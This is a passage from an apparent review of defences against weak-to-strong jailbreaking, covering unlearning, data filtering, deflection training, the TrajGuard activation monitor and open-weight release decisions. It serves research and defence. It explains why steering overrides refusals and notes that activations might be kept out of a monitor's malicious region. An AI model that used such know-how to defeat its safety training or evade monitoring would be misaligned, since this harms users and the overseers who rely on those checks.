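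The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version to Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and tried seven ways of retraining it on WMDP material. The model resisted relearning better than one given unlearning alone, but its score on a general exam fell by 4.88% on average, and rival methods balanced the two about as well. The researchers attribute the weak result to too little repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A large developer could test that explanation, but an outside group would struggle to pay for it.

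### Knowledge supplied from outside

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, which suggests that the two protections complement each other. But no combination of protections held up when the researchers also retrained the model.

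A guide pair that has the relevant facts can also supply them to the target, as in the earlier example where the target's preference for Lisbon came entirely from the guides. Filtering the target's training data can't prevent this.

How much danger this adds depends on what the large model can do with the facts. O'Brien and colleagues remark that a model that repeats search results helps little, because someone with a search tool can read them directly. Someone with an informed guide could likewise ask the guide. The larger target becomes useful when the task requires combining facts, finding errors or planning, and filtering a narrow set of documents out of its training data leaves most of those abilities intact. O'Brien and colleagues did not test guided decoding, and no one has measured how much a large filtered model gains from small informed guides.

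Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or comply with a bad request without any rare facts, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents. For the same reason, filtering can limit the knowledge a target has to draw on, but it can't be relied on to stop a guide pair from making the target more willing to answer.

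### Training a target to withstand steering

Zhao and colleagues tried a simple defence against their own attack. They applied 100 steps of gradient ascent to the safety-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, using 200 harmful questions with answers, which made the model less likely to produce such answers. Its accuracy on arithmetic word problems, with one worked example in the prompt, fell only slightly, from 32.2% to 31.5%.

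The introduction to Zhao and colleagues' paper says that the defence reduces the attack success rate by 20%. The paper's later section on defences reports a fall of 5% to 10% for weak-to-strong jailbreaking, and 20% to 40% for a different attack that searches through sampling settings. The 5% to 10% range is therefore the relevant one for guided decoding. It is measured in percentage points, so an attack that had succeeded about 99% of the time would still succeed about 90% of the time.

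The steering rule helps explain why the defence did so little. In the earlier example, the target gave the first token of an answer a probability of 0.1%, and steering still made it begin an answer 90% of the time. Making that token ten times less likely would lower the rate to 47%, and making it a hundred times less likely would lower it to 8%. Whoever steers the model also chooses α, so they can offset some of the added resistance. More gradient ascent might make the target more resistant, but too much of it ruins a model's other abilities.

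Another approach is to extend safety training beyond the opening of an answer. Safe and unsafe models differ most in the first few tokens they produce, so Qi and colleagues trained models to recover from a bad start, using responses that begin to comply and then refuse. But Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategic Deflection* that an attacker who alters the probabilities at every step can suppress a late refusal as easily as an early one.

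As an alternative to relying on refusals, they trained models to give a harmless answer on a related subject when forced to comply. For example, when asked for a false news story about a politician, such a model explains how to check whether a story is reliable.

The training data came from 100 harmful instructions and 34 compliant opening phrases. For each combination, the researchers prepared a harmless and a harmful answer with the same opening, then trained the model to prefer the harmless one. Because the openings match, the model has to learn the difference from what follows.

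They tested three small models on the 520 AdvBench requests, with a language model judging whether each answer contained harmful content. The attack changed the token probabilities directly to force a compliant opening and suppress the vocabulary of refusal. These are its success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Original (%) | Trained to recover into a refusal (%) | Trained to deflect (%) |
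|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6 | 59.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3 | not tested | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | not tested | 13.1 |

Without an attack, the models trained to deflect still refused most harmful requests, and their scores on four short tests of general ability hardly changed. So the method appears to be effective with few side effects, at least on models of this size.

The attack used no guide pair, so these figures are weak evidence about weak-to-strong jailbreaking. It also forced an opening much like the ones in the training data, which made the test easier for deflection. Deflection could succeed or fail against guides. If the guides differ mainly on the first few tokens, the target's own predictions will determine most of what follows, and it may deflect as trained. But the unsafe and safe guides' predictions might also differ when the target starts giving a harmless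 answer to a harmful request, and that difference would keep pushing the target back towards a harmful one. An experiment with an ordinary guide pair and a deflecting target would settle this.

The training algorithm made a large difference. Rachidy and colleagues used a version of preference training that also rewards the model for making the preferred answer likely. When they trained Llama 3.2 on the same data with the more common version, which lacks that extra reward, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time. The models trained with each version had both learned the preferences in the training data, so good training results did not guarantee resistance to the attack.

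Some newer models reason about safety before they answer, which may help more than any of these add-ons. But Lu and colleagues' revised weak-to-strong method worked even on gpt-oss-120b, which had largely resisted the original, so a defence that stops one way of combining the models may fail against another.

### Protections that depend on who runs the model

A company that keeps its weights private has more options. The simplest is to withhold the token probabilities that guided decoding needs. However, researchers and developers who use those probabilities for harmless purposes, such as measuring a model's confidence, would also lose access to them.

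A company can also check what users ask and what the model produces. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tracks the model's internal activations while it writes. They reason that a disguised prompt can look harmless, but the disguise becomes less effective as the model starts to write out a harmful answer.

To set up the monitor, the researchers ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions through each model and recorded where the activations fell. The monitor scores each new token as its distance from the harmless region minus its distance from the malicious one, so the score rises as the text becomes more harmful. It smooths the score over recent tokens and several layers, and pauses generation if the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. A language model then reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and decides whether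 to stop. If it finds nothing wrong, the score resets and generation continues.

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on 12 prompt-based attacks against four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They report an average defence rate of 95%, which counts attacks that would have failed anyway. On average, the attacks succeeded about 65% of the time without a defence and about 5% with the monitor. The best alternative, a separate safety model that screened prompts, let through about 8% of attacks but added roughly eight times as much delay per token as the monitor.

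For most attacks, the monitor stepped in after about 18 to 33 tokens. With the monitor, the share of sensitive but harmless questions that were blocked rose by 1.5 percentage points. Without the second check, the rate of false alarms rose by 18.4 points.

Liu and colleagues did not test guided decoding, but a monitor of this kind might detect it because the target's activations depend on the steered text, which the target has to read to predict the next token. The researchers warn that someone who knows how the monitor works and has full access to the model could try to keep the activations out of the malicious region.

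They also say the method currently works only with open-weight models, because it needs access to the model's activations. But a company that runs a closed model can read its activations too, and is much better placed to benefit, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it can run it without the monitor.

Old versions of a model need similar care. Wu and colleagues showed that comparing a model with a version retrained after a deletion request can make the deleted text easier to extract than it was from the old model alone. A company that runs both versions on its own servers can withdraw the old one and stop showing its probabilities. If it has already published the old weights, people will keep their copies, and publishing the retrained version lets them compare the two. Leaving sensitive data out of training before the first release avoids this problem, because no released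 version has learned it.

### Deciding whether to release the weights

Protections that depend on the company stop working once a model's weights are published. Anyone who downloads the model can see every probability, skip the monitor and keep old versions indefinitely. Refusals, deflection and circuit breaking remain in the downloaded model, but users can train them away. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier attempts at tamper-resistant models failed within several hundred steps of retraining, and often sooner.

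It is risky to judge an open model by the standards for a closed one. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons, such as biological weapons, and it activated stronger protections as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. O'Brien and colleagues quote both companies' statements, which concern models that run on company servers, where classifiers can block requests. An open model with the same knowledge would have no such protection, and O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months.

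The case for openness is also strong. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, notes that open weights let researchers around the world improve models and fix their flaws, although few of them could afford to build one. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models make the technology more transparent and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Safety research also relies on open weights. Zhao and colleagues needed them to measure weak-to-strong jailbreaking, and Deeb and Roger needed them to show that unlearned facts come back. With a closed model, outsiders would have to take the developer's word that unlearning had worked.

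But the same edition warns that once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw every copy. A developer can fix a closed model after a new attack appears, but the released version of an open model has to withstand attacks invented after its release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that data filtering shows promise for making open-weight models harder to misuse, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as drawbacks. It adds that filtering appears to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most leading developers do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Without those details, outsiders can't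 tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it and refuses requests for it.

Developers should judge whether an open model has hazardous knowledge mainly by what its weights encode. Low scores on direct questions and high refusal rates aren't enough to show that the knowledge is absent. *DETER* uses a more useful test, measuring how much data and computation it takes to bring a model up to the level of one trained without any filtering. A model that reaches that level in a few hundred training steps still has most of the knowledge, however firmly it refuses. Even a good result would only show that the attacks tried so far need a lot of data and computation, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own results.

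Refusals still have value in an open model. Most people who download one will never retrain or steer it. Refusals protect these users from harmful answers they didn't want and deter casual misuse. They also cover behaviour such as abuse or harassment, which needs no special knowledge and filtering does little to prevent.

Withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable open model already contains the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models, including the unfiltered one, partly on the grounds that they were weaker than existing open models of similar size. That argument is harder to make for a model stronger than any already public.

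Filtering makes a model less useful to legitimate users, since the same biology that could help an attacker can help someone working on a vaccine. This loss is smaller because the model can still use documents supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users of a closed model access to a database of sensitive material. Scientists running an open filtered model could supply their own papers, but so could anyone else who had them.
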